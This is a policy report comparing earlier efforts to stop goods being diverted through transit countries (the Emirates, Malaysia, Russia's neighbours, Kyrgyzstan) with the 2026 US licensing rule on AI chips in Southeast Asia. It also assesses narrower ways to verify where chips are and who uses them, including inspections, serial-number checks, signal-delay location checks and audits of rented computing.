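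US diplomats were pressing the Emirates to pass an export control law by 2005, according to *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (Dunne, 2012). In 2006 the diplomats believed a container there was carrying American aluminum sheet to Iran, and they asked Emirati officials to search it. The Emirates refused because the container was only in transit and no international control list covered the metal. Singapore's government now makes a similar argument about AI chips.

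On February 26, 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a new "Country Group C" for "destinations of diversion concern". The criteria in its notice, *Country Group C* (2007), include a large transit trade, weak export controls and a government unwilling or unable to help the US intercept goods. Exporters to a listed country might need more licenses, face stricter reviews and wait longer while officials checked the buyers. The notice named no country, but Dunne writes that the US made clear the proposal was aimed at the Emirates.

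The Emirates responded within two weeks. On March 12 their economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said the government was approving a law drafted with the US Commerce Department and that she was "very confident" of staying off the list, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). Later that month a senior Commerce official told colleagues that the Emirates would not be on the list, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the trade lawyer Burns (2007). The law passed in August and took effect on September 1. BIS appears never to have put any country in Group C.

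After two years of ordinary diplomacy had failed to produce a law, the threat helped to produce one in about six months. But the US lifted the threat five months before the law passed, and so gave up much of its leverage over how the Emirates would apply it.

Applying the law took much longer. In October 2007 a US delegation told Emirati officials that the law was a sufficient basis for export controls, according to a leaked cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. The officials were still asking basic questions, such as how to set up a licensing system. The Emirates amended the law within a year, which Dunne takes as a sign that they may have rushed the original. By March 2012 they had not published the list of goods that needed a license, so exporters and customs officers could not check shipments against it.

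Accounts of the export law's early results differ but are compatible, because Emirati officials often used other powers, such as the power to cancel a trader's visa or withdraw a company's license. *Business as Usual in the UAE* (Burns, 2008) reports that the deputy president of Dubai's Iranian Business Council told the New York Times in April 2008 that the law "virtually had no effect". US officials said recent Emirati actions had encouraged them, but the details were classified. Jacobson, of the Washington Institute think tank, wrote that Iranian businessmen were finding it harder to get visas, business licenses and bank accounts in Dubai.

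The Wisconsin Project's list shows more Emirati seizures after 2007. In 2008 officers stopped 240 kilograms of zirconium, a Malaysian shipment of specialized aluminum tubes, and Chinese titanium sheets bound for Iran. But an Iranian company also shipped computer parts worth more than $30 million through its Dubai subsidiaries between 2008 and 2012. More recently, American prosecutors have alleged that front companies in the Emirates bought computer processors and other electronics for Iran from 2018 to 2025 and posed as the end users, according to Comsure's *A US resident is arrested for operating front companies in the UAE*. Smugglers of AI chips allegedly use the same method. These cases show that the route stayed open, but not whether less passed through it, because the list covers only discovered schemes.

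Lawful trade with the Emirates did not visibly suffer. US goods exports there rose 35.7% in 2008, to $15.7 billion, according to USTR's *Foreign Trade Barriers*. High oil prices probably helped, and the US never carried out its threat. In Southeast Asia, the license requirement took effect before governments could offer anything in return, so companies were already losing shipments and loans.

Dunne attributes most of the Emirates' later progress to the country's 2008 decision to build nuclear power stations. It had to reassure foreign suppliers that sensitive equipment would not leak to its neighbors, which gave it a lasting reason to build an export control system.

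*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), the rule that moved the Emirates into a group of favored partners in July 2026, calls the country a regional leader in strategic trade controls, but also cites its military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of investment in the US. BIS still requires licenses for AI chips, and the two local AI companies it exempts must become American companies by next April or apply to stay exempt. If a close military partner can get no better terms after nineteen years of reform, Malaysia is unlikely to regain unrestricted access just by passing a better law.

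### Malaysia, 2003 to 2010

In October 2003 authorities intercepted five containers of parts for gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, on their way to Libya. The parts came from a network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. The Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering had made them and sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai in 2002 and 2003, according to the Wisconsin Project. Khan's aide B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan based in Dubai, organized the deal.

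Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law at the time. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security, writes that the country had tended to put economic prosperity ahead of concerns about trafficking. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to control exports that could help build weapons of mass destruction. Malaysia began drafting a law in 2005, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*, and parliament passed it in April 2010.

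The role of American pressure is harder to establish in Malaysia than in the Emirates, because the US does not seem to have published a threat with a deadline. In *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) attributes the law to the UN resolution. But the law came just before the Nuclear Security Summit in Washington, which Malaysia's prime minister attended. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), the government denied any connection. The law had been in preparation for five years, so the summit probably influenced its timing more than the decision to pass it.

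In the meantime, smugglers kept using Malaysia. Many criminal cases after 2004 involved it as a transshipment point, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*. The aluminum tubes that the Emirates seized in August 2008 also came from Malaysia.

There is no good measure of how the act affected the trade after 2010. On the act's tenth anniversary, the NNSA, a US nuclear security agency, called Malaysia a regional "champion" of strategic trade controls (NNSA 2021). This praise is evidence that officials cooperated well, but not that smuggling fell. For AI chips, the act's clearest practical result is that customs officers could use it when they seized servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in 2026.

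The act fits the dispute over AI chips badly because Malaysia's parliament wrote it for an earlier one, when the US and the UN wanted the country to stop trade in weapons-related goods. Malaysia's permit rule for AI chips rests on the act, so it still depends on a suspected link to such weapons.

The centrifuge trade was also easier to trace than the chip trade. One factory made the parts, and the containers carried a Malaysian company's label. AI servers arrive in Malaysia from abroad, pass through several resellers and may leave under a false description.

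### The Iran sanctions law of 2010

In July 2010 Congress wrote the Group C idea into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Destinations of Diversion Concern*, the president "shall designate" a country if he determines that its government allows substantial diversion of certain sensitive goods to Iran. Exporters would then need a license to send such goods to that country, and their applications would face a presumption of denial.

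The statute also let the president delay the license requirement for 12 months if a country was strengthening its export controls, stopping diversion to Iran and enforcing UN resolutions, according to the U.S. Code. A designation would end once he certified that the country had adequately strengthened its controls. The November 2026 rule has no such terms. BIS considers a government's record when it reviews each license application, but it has not said what Malaysia or Thailand would have to do to come off the list of five.

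No president appears to have designated a country. The duty to designate begins only when the president determines that a government allows diversion, and he can avoid making that finding. The Emirates were the obvious candidate, but they also hosted US forces, and designating them would have penalized American exporters in one of their larger markets.

Pressure on banks had a much larger effect on the Emirates' trade with Iran. After the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions in June 2010, the Emirati central bank told all financial institutions to comply. Dunne found that officials had closed 41 bank accounts under laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, not under the 2007 export law. Newspapers had reported these closures as the shutdown of more than 40 companies in a crackdown on illegal trade in sensitive goods.

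Trade between the Emirates and Iran then fell from about $23 billion a year to about $4 billion. Much of it had been American and European goods re-exported to Iran. Goods for weapons programs can only have been a small part of this trade, so most of the lost trade was probably in ordinary products. Iran was also short of foreign currency in these years, which would have cut its imports anyway. Even so, traders in Dubai lost a lot of business, although the US had never designated their country.

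### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments banned many exports to it, and some of the goods began to travel through neighboring countries. GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* explains that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross between them with few border checks. Georgia's re-exports also rose sharply. Turkey exported more to both Russia and Central Asia, according to an analysis reported in bne IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom*.

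Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, studied this with monthly export records for pairs of countries, covering 5,369 product categories from January 2017 to December 2022. With records this detailed, researchers can compare a sanctioned product with an unsanctioned one going to the same country in the same month. A boom in Kazakhstan's economy would raise its imports of both, while sanctions evasion should raise imports of the sanctioned product more.

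Three economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that the EU's direct exports to Russia fell sharply after March 2022, while its exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose. They call this "suggestive" of evasion, since export records show where goods were declared to be going, not who finally used them. Usov's *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia* reports that the bank said the scale was limited. The rerouted trade replaced only part of what Russia had lost.

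In a later version of the study, Chupilkin and colleagues describe a simpler method. Exporters sent goods across Russia to its neighbors, and some never arrived. The exporting countries recorded the shipments, but the destination countries recorded no matching imports. The economists estimate that these missing goods made up around half of the total they measured. Smugglers of AI chips can't easily copy this method, because there is no reason to route a server bound for Malaysia through China.

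Western pressure did not end the trade. Shipments of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*. The high-priority list ranges from capacitors to machine tools.

The US has pressured banks as well as traders. In December 2023 President Biden authorized sanctions on foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, and the penalties could include losing access to the US banking system. Banks in Turkey, the Emirates, Kazakhstan and China then delayed or refused many payments from Russia, including some for goods that were not under sanctions.

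A bank might earn a few hundred dollars for processing a $100,000 payment, but losing access to dollars could ruin it. Refusing a lawful Russian customer is therefore safer than investigating what the customer is buying. Turkey's exports to Russia fell in 2024, but nobody can easily tell how much of the lost trade was evasion and how much was lawful, because a refused payment leaves little evidence of what the goods were for. Banks in Southeast Asia face a similar choice now that they are asking data centers about their Chinese customers.

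### The EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

The European Union can also restrict exports to a whole country. It created this power, the "anti-circumvention tool", in June 2023 and first used it on April 23, 2026, against Kyrgyzstan. EU companies may no longer sell Kyrgyz buyers computer-controlled machine tools, which can make parts for drones and missiles, or certain telecommunications equipment. That equipment includes routers and modems, according to Fergana's *EU Hits Kyrgyzstan With First-Ever Anti-Circumvention Sanctions in 20th Russia Package*. Hungary and Slovakia had held up the sanctions package since February for other reasons or to secure their own terms, which shows how slowly the EU can act on a threat when all 27 governments have to agree.

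Ukrinform's *EU Commission reveals details of 20th sanctions package against Russia* reports that the EU justified the ban by citing Kyrgyzstan's "systematic and persistent failure" to prevent re-exports. According to the EU, shipments of sensitive goods from the EU to Kyrgyzstan had risen by about 800% since 2022, and Kyrgyz re-exports of such goods to Russia by about 1,200%, Particle's *EU Uses First Country-Level Sanctions Tool to Curb Kyrgyz Re-Exports to Russia* reports. Both rose from a small base, but growth this fast is hard to explain by Kyrgyzstan's own needs. The law firm Kinstellar points out that the EU could apply the same test to other countries.

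Like the American license requirement for Southeast Asia, the EU's ban on exporting certain goods to Kyrgyzstan depends on the destination, so it treats an honest factory in Bishkek the same as a smuggler. The ban is harsher than the license requirement because no Kyrgyz buyer can get the banned goods from the EU, but it covers far fewer products than the threats against the Emirates did. Kyrgyz importers can still buy machine tools from China. The ban is less than eight months old, which is too recent for trade data to show much.

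### How AI chips differ

| Case | Main goods | Suppliers | Position of the transit country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, 2007 | Aircraft parts, metals and computers | Companies in many countries | US military partner with a large trade with Iran |
| Malaysia, 2003 to 2010 | Centrifuge parts | One local factory | Important trade with the US |
| Kyrgyzstan, 2026 | Machine tools and telecommunications equipment | Companies in the EU, China and elsewhere | Open border with Russia |
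| Southeast Asia, 2026 | AI servers | Mostly Nvidia, with chips made by TSMC | Needs American chips, but has many Chinese customers |

AI servers are worth far more than most of these goods. In the 1990s Tahir allegedly arranged for two containers of centrifuge parts to go through Dubai to Iran for $3 million, roughly the price of a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips today. Smugglers can therefore afford false leases, replica servers and several layers of resellers. The high price also makes it worthwhile for a government or manufacturer to track each machine, which it would not be for a box of capacitors.

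Few companies supply AI chips, which gives Washington an advantage it lacked in 2007. Goods for Iran came through Dubai from the US, Germany, China, India and many other countries, so tighter American licensing could have stopped only some of them. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and it reportedly halted server shipments to four countries about a week after the November rule took effect. A threat that one company can carry out this quickly is more believable than the threat of Group C was.

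The effect of pressure also depended on the transit country's other relationships. The Emirates relied on the US for weapons and military protection, and they passed a law within months of the threat. Kyrgyzstan trades across an open border with Russia, and years of Western pressure did not stop its re-exports. Malaysia falls somewhere in between, because it needs American chips but also depends on trade with China and on Chinese data center customers. Unlike Kyrgyzstan, it has a customs border between itself and the final buyer, so its officers can stop a server at the airport. But customs checks can't stop a foreign customer from renting a server that stays in Malaysia, and none of the earlier cases involved goods that could be used from abroad in this way.

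## Whether cutting off a country stops the flow, and narrower alternatives

The November 2026 rule makes almost every non-American buyer in five countries ask for permission, because BIS considers the countries themselves risky. The United States could instead check particular buyers or track particular chips. Companies and officials already use some of these narrower methods, and Congress may soon require one of them.

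### The case for licensing a whole country

Before the rule, US officials often learned who had bought a server in Malaysia or Thailand only after something had gone wrong. Now the seller has to apply before shipping, so officials can question a doubtful buyer first. Lying to BIS in an application is also an offense under US law, wherever the servers end up.

Licensing also cuts off the supply that smugglers drew on. Until November, a trader in Kuala Lumpur, a few hours' flight from Shanghai, could stockpile Nvidia's best chips without permission. New stock now needs a license. This argument is weaker for chips already in the region, because a smuggler who holds them can ignore the new requirement. One newsletter estimates that Singapore and Malaysia imported at least $13 billion of Nvidia GPUs in the first four months of 2026.

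The third argument is that a license requirement makes host countries share the cost of diversion. They earned rent, construction work and investment from the chips, while the security risk fell on the United States. Within two weeks, Malaysia told data centers to follow the American rule, much as the Emirates passed an export control law within months of a threat in 2007. But the cost falls mostly on cloud companies, builders and lenders, few of which had any say in how customs officers work.

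### Does the trade move to the next country?

If buyers only move their orders from Malaysia to the Philippines, the rule hurts Malaysia without helping the United States. According to the National Law Review, when BIS tightened its controls, demand for advanced chips plummeted in China and rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to supply China with computing power. But the article gives no figures for the shift, and it describes a move from China to its neighbors, not from one transit country to another.

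The October 2023 rule provides a rough test of whether buyers move from one transit country to another. It imposed a license requirement on exports to Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates but left out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If buyers had switched, orders should have grown fastest in the countries BIS left out. Malaysia imported more processors from Taiwan in two months of 2025 than in all of 2024, and the alleged Supermicro scheme, which involved a buyer in Bangkok, began at about the time of the 2023 rule.

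This evidence is weak because Malaysia also had cheap land and a border with Singapore, data centers were multiplying in most of the world, and buyers were rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule in those two months. The economists who studied trade with Russia compared sanctioned and unsanctioned products month by month, but no published study appears to do the same for AI chips in controlled and uncontrolled countries.

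Vietnam's record also suggests that restricting a country does not simply move the trade elsewhere. C4ADS found restricted chips still passing through Vietnam, although exports there required a license for most of the period it studied. Some of the trade evidently stayed, because smugglers who lie about the goods can still use a country that requires licenses.

Supporters of the rule reply that the US can follow the trade by adding countries to the list, as A&O Shearman notes, and that the 12 million TPP limit already applies everywhere outside the US. This argument is stronger for rentals than for smuggling. A company that rents out chips needs a building and megawatts of power, so it cannot easily move from Johor to Manila in a few months, and the limit would still apply there.

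A smuggler needs an office, a bank account and a freight company. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that shell companies in Malaysia or elsewhere relabel the chips, ship them to China and then disappear. Because these companies are temporary, smugglers lose little by opening the next one in a different country.

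### Honest buyers, scarce officials, Huawei and the H200

The rule delays many buyers who have done nothing wrong. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company that opened a Malaysian hub. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he said more safeguards were good if they removed the bad players.

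The US chip industry's trade association made a similar complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, objecting that it would impose licenses and quotas on mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how many they bought (SIA 2025). The new rule covers far fewer countries but is stricter on small orders. The old rule exempted up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year. BIS has now removed that exception, as Holland & Knight point out, so a university in Penang needs a license for a single server.

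Restoring the exemption at a much lower limit, perhaps 32 chips a year, would help universities and startups. But it would also help a military laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips, and a smuggler could divide a large order among many front companies. BIS would have to decide whether allowing those purchases is worse than restricting legitimate small buyers.

BIS also has few people and old technology for the job. Avellar and Grunewald describe significant problems with its existing checks, and they think the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year would still be too little. That is less than the $510 million of servers that allegedly reached China in a few weeks of the Supermicro scheme. In the rule's defense, an official can spot a suspicious buyer on an application far more quickly than investigators can find its servers afterwards, and the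 exemption for American companies keeps some of the largest orders out of the queue. If the queue is long anyway, the shortage of staff will delay honest buyers.

Another objection is that Chinese companies will buy from Huawei instead, giving it the money and customers to improve its chips. President Trump used this argument to justify H200 sales to China, and it applies equally to rentals in Johor. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead without investment in innovation at home. The reply is that Chinese companies would buy Huawei chips anyway, and that delay is worth having. Judging by the applications for American chips, Huawei cannot yet meet the demand, so many of these companies would have less computing power in the short term.

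Washington has approved hundreds of thousands of H200 chips for Chinese companies while telling Malaysia that diversion to China is unacceptable, which is harder to defend. Officials can point out that licensed sales come with strict conditions, and that much of the smuggling involves newer Blackwell chips, which the US does not license for China. That distinction is less convincing to a Malaysian operator renting H200s to Alibaba, because Alibaba has approval to buy the same model.

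### Ten ways to check on a chip

In a September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald describe narrower checks that the US could put in place within about a year. They drew methods from nuclear inspections, banking and earlier work on AI, and grouped them by whether they verify a chip's location, buyer or use. They rated how effective each method would be against state-backed buyers, commercial companies using fronts, and brokers that exist only to resell chips.

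| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | None | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Expensive, and smugglers can stage it |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Some, at setup | Fake video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Some | Fake video |
| Asking for random chips back | High | Some | Needs a registry and trained embassy staff |
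| Timing signals to the chip | High | None | Works only when the chip is running |
| Closer checks on buyers | Medium | None | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of those checks | Medium | None | Sellers may not report a buyer |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Low | None | Plausible front companies |
| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Some | Customers can use several providers |

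The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods. Some ratings look too high. "High" is supposed to mean that a method is hard for all three kinds of opponent to evade, yet the paper describes how smugglers in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled inspectors and how someone could falsify signal timing. Its main recommendation, which holds up better, is to run cheap automatic checks all the time, follow up oddities by video, and send inspectors only to the riskiest sites. Independent auditors could do much of the work, but the US has no system for accrediting them.

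### Checks on buyers and shared buyer lists

A seller that follows the paper's method for closer checks would first collect the buyer's registration, owners, directors, intended use and data center addresses. It would next compare the names with US sanctions and export lists, usually with software that also searches company registers for hidden links. It would then sign a form for BIS stating that it found no warning signs or resolved any it found.

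This would probably have raised questions about the transshipment company in the Lui case. It would do little against an independent company that later decides to resell, which may be what happened with the Gigabyte rack. It also depends on companies being truthful about their owners.

Governments could share the information sellers already have about their buyers. Malaysian officials could use the buyer list they have requested from Washington to decide which importers to visit, but it would not show who bought from those importers. The list would be more useful if customs compared it with later export declarations. For example, a company that bought 500 servers and is now exporting 500 boxes of "computer parts" would be worth visiting.

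Another problem is that a customer refused by one cloud provider can split its work among several, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. A customer could get around the November rule's limit the same way. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers could share warnings about customers, much as banks already do about suspected fraud.

### Inspections and serial numbers

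Before they arrive, inspectors need to know what should be in the building. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald propose, the operator first sends its inventory, a rack map and the names of the staff who will be present. Inspectors then choose machines at random, compare serial numbers with BIS's records, switch machines on and look for tampered labels.

The paper recommends checking names because one of the Supermicro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Switching the machines on is even more important, since it would have exposed the replica servers.

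A registry of serial numbers would allow a cheaper check. BIS would pick chips at random and tell the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose an operator claims 2,000 chips in Johor but has sold 200 of them to a buyer in China. The chance that 20 random requests include at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the operator had sold half its chips, five requests, each for a randomly chosen chip, would catch it 97% of the time. The operator might still get a sold chip back from Shanghai in time, but it would have to do so for every sold chip requested, without losing any in customs.

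Honest operators would also have to take chips out of working servers. In a study the paper cites, a US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s a year because of faults, or roughly nine chips in 2,000. The paper therefore expects random returns to add little work, which is true of a few requests a year, but 20 would roughly triple the number of chips the Johor operator has to remove. Removing a chip from Nvidia's newer racks, in which 72 chips work as one machine, might be more disruptive.

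### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to prove where it is. The method relies on a secret key stored in each modern AI chip and on "landmark" servers, whose locations the checker knows:

1. A landmark in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
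3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the time the round trip took.
4. The checker converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds,

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away, which rules out all of mainland China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least about 38 milliseconds. Cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply, so the chip is probably much closer than 1,000 kilometers.

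The same reply is weaker evidence of location near the Chinese border. Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometers from Hanoi, so a landmark in Vietnam would need a reply within a few milliseconds, and even that might not rule out a site just across the border. A smuggler could also stretch the 1,000 kilometers to about 1,500 by using a special link that carries signals through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond, but that still would not reach mainland China from Singapore.

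A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is. A chip in Johor might take 50 milliseconds to answer because its provider sends traffic through Tokyo, and a chip in Shanghai might take as long. If BIS treated every slow reply as suspicious, it would harm honest operators with poor connections, but if it ignored slow replies, a smuggler could avoid detection by adding a delay. An attacker could also fake a fast reply by extracting a chip's key or taking control of a landmark server.

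The method cannot locate chips that are still in boxes, because they cannot reply. It would therefore have missed the servers that smugglers allegedly repacked in a warehouse before anyone had installed them, at least until somebody asked why they had never come online. It would not detect rentals either, because a chip in Johor replies from Johor regardless of who is using it.

The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to write and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, one rack of Blackwell chips costs about $3 million. Researchers have already built a basic version of the method for the H100.

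Customers who use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence install a program on their servers that sends data to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with the H100 generation, but only Blackwell and newer chips can use it to prove their identity cryptographically. This excludes the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases, although the prototype suggests that Nvidia could add the feature for them.

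Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery. It has not given foreign cloud companies a deadline for installing the tool or explained how audits will establish a location. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Nvidia could stop selling to a company that refuses.

### Measuring what customers use

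Only records from the cloud company can show who is using a chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors check how much computing each customer received, with the formula

computing = peak speed × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

For 900 H100s at 989 trillion operations per second, running at 70% of peak for 30 days, this gives about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The November rule has no such measure, because TPP measures how fast the rented chips are, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company can rent 757 H100s all year without a license, but not 2,000 for a single month, although the first rental supplies about four and a half times as much computing. A limit on total computing might better reflect what a customer could train, but it would require much more private data from the operator, which confidentiality agreements often protect.

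BIS could use similar records to check the exemption for recommender systems. Ansari reports that in one set of tests, software used signs such as power use and network traffic to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy. The tests did not involve customers trying to hide their activity, and telling a recommender system from a chatbot is a different task from recognizing training.

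### Trusted operators

A government can also let sellers ship to approved companies without a license for each order. To be approved, a company must let officials examine its ownership, customers and security, and agree to keep records and accept visits. The approval can expire, and officials can withdraw it.

The US has a list of approved companies in the Emirates, but only two local companies are on it. The November rule also abolished a wider scheme for trusted data centers in other countries, which required the centers to keep inventories and report twice a year. Malaysian operators therefore lost a route to approval that existed on paper, just as they came under a license requirement.

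Bringing back the approved-user program would help a data center that has few Chinese customers and can afford lawyers. It would do less for a startup with one server hall, and a list as short as the Emirati one would exclude most of Malaysia's industry. Approval would not stop a dishonest manager, as the allegations against Supermicro's co-founder suggest. The Emirati firm G42 is developing a system to show approved users what its chips are doing, which might make approval programs more trustworthy if outsiders can check it.

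### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location check on exported AI chips. It calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate", so it does not require signal timing specifically. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

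The measure is now close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include it. This version would let the department choose between tracking a chip's location and monitoring inventory. Both houses still have to pass the defense bill, and the president has to sign it.

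The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict cloud access to AI chips. The House apparently passed it by 369 votes to 22, the count that Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers* gives for a bill extending export controls to cloud computing. The act is not among the three bills going into the defense package, but one of those three, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions with a similar aim. The White House added these provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

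If these bills become law, data centers will find it harder to argue that BIS lacks authority for the 12 million TPP limit. They would not settle whether rentals were already illegal before November 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would also block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but apparently not H200s, so Malaysia could still complain of a double standard.

Chip companies have resisted compulsory tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia said that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible, and the bill could add compliance costs. On November 30, the day before its executives began testifying to Congress, Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some customers, which makes the technical objection harder for it to raise. It also asked Congress to pass a law authorizing the remote access rule, although in July it had warned that limits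 on remote access could have "a material impact on our business". Whether tracking would work at scale is still a reasonable concern, because Nvidia's tool covers only a small share of the GPUs it has sold.

The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill is aimed at people inside the smuggling networks, such as warehouse workers who repack servers in unmarked boxes. They may know things that no database records, and a share of the fine in a $100 million case could be large. The House has yet to vote on the bill.

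### Comparing the options

| Option | Catches smuggled chips? | Catches rentals to Chinese companies? | Cost to the host country | Time to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| License for the whole country | Before shipment, if the application looks wrong | Only if the applicant reveals them | High: delays most non-American buyers | In force |
| Seller checks on buyers | Front companies, but few later resales | Yes, if the customer list is honest | Low to moderate | Partly in force |
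| Shared buyer lists | Missing machines at the first buyer | No | Low | Weeks, if the US or Nvidia agrees |
| On-site inspection | Yes, if inspectors test the machines | Only with access to customer records | Low, but foreign inspectors raise questions of sovereignty | Now for a few sites; longer for many |
| Serial-number registry and random returns | Yes, once chips have a registered owner | No | Low | About a year |
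| Signal timing | Yes, once chips are running | No | Very low | About a year, longer for old chips |
| Audits of rented computing power | No | Yes, within one provider | Moderate: customers lose privacy | About a year |
| Trusted-operator list | Discourages it among approved companies | Yes, if approval covers customers | Low for approved companies, high for the rest | Over a year in the Emirates |

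The deployment times are rough estimates, and several depend on a foreign government's consent. No single narrow check covers both smuggling and renting. Combining signal timing with audits of rented computing power would come closest, and would cost the host country much less than requiring a license for every server. But these checks would not be ready for about a year, and a seller cannot force them on a data center that already has all the chips it wants.

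Licensing could supply that pressure. BIS could approve a Johor operator's next order on condition that it reports the location of its chips and opens its rental records, then ease these requirements for companies with a good record. Rudometkin said his company would install Nvidia's tool if that helped its Malaysian customers get approval. BIS has not said whether installing it would help.
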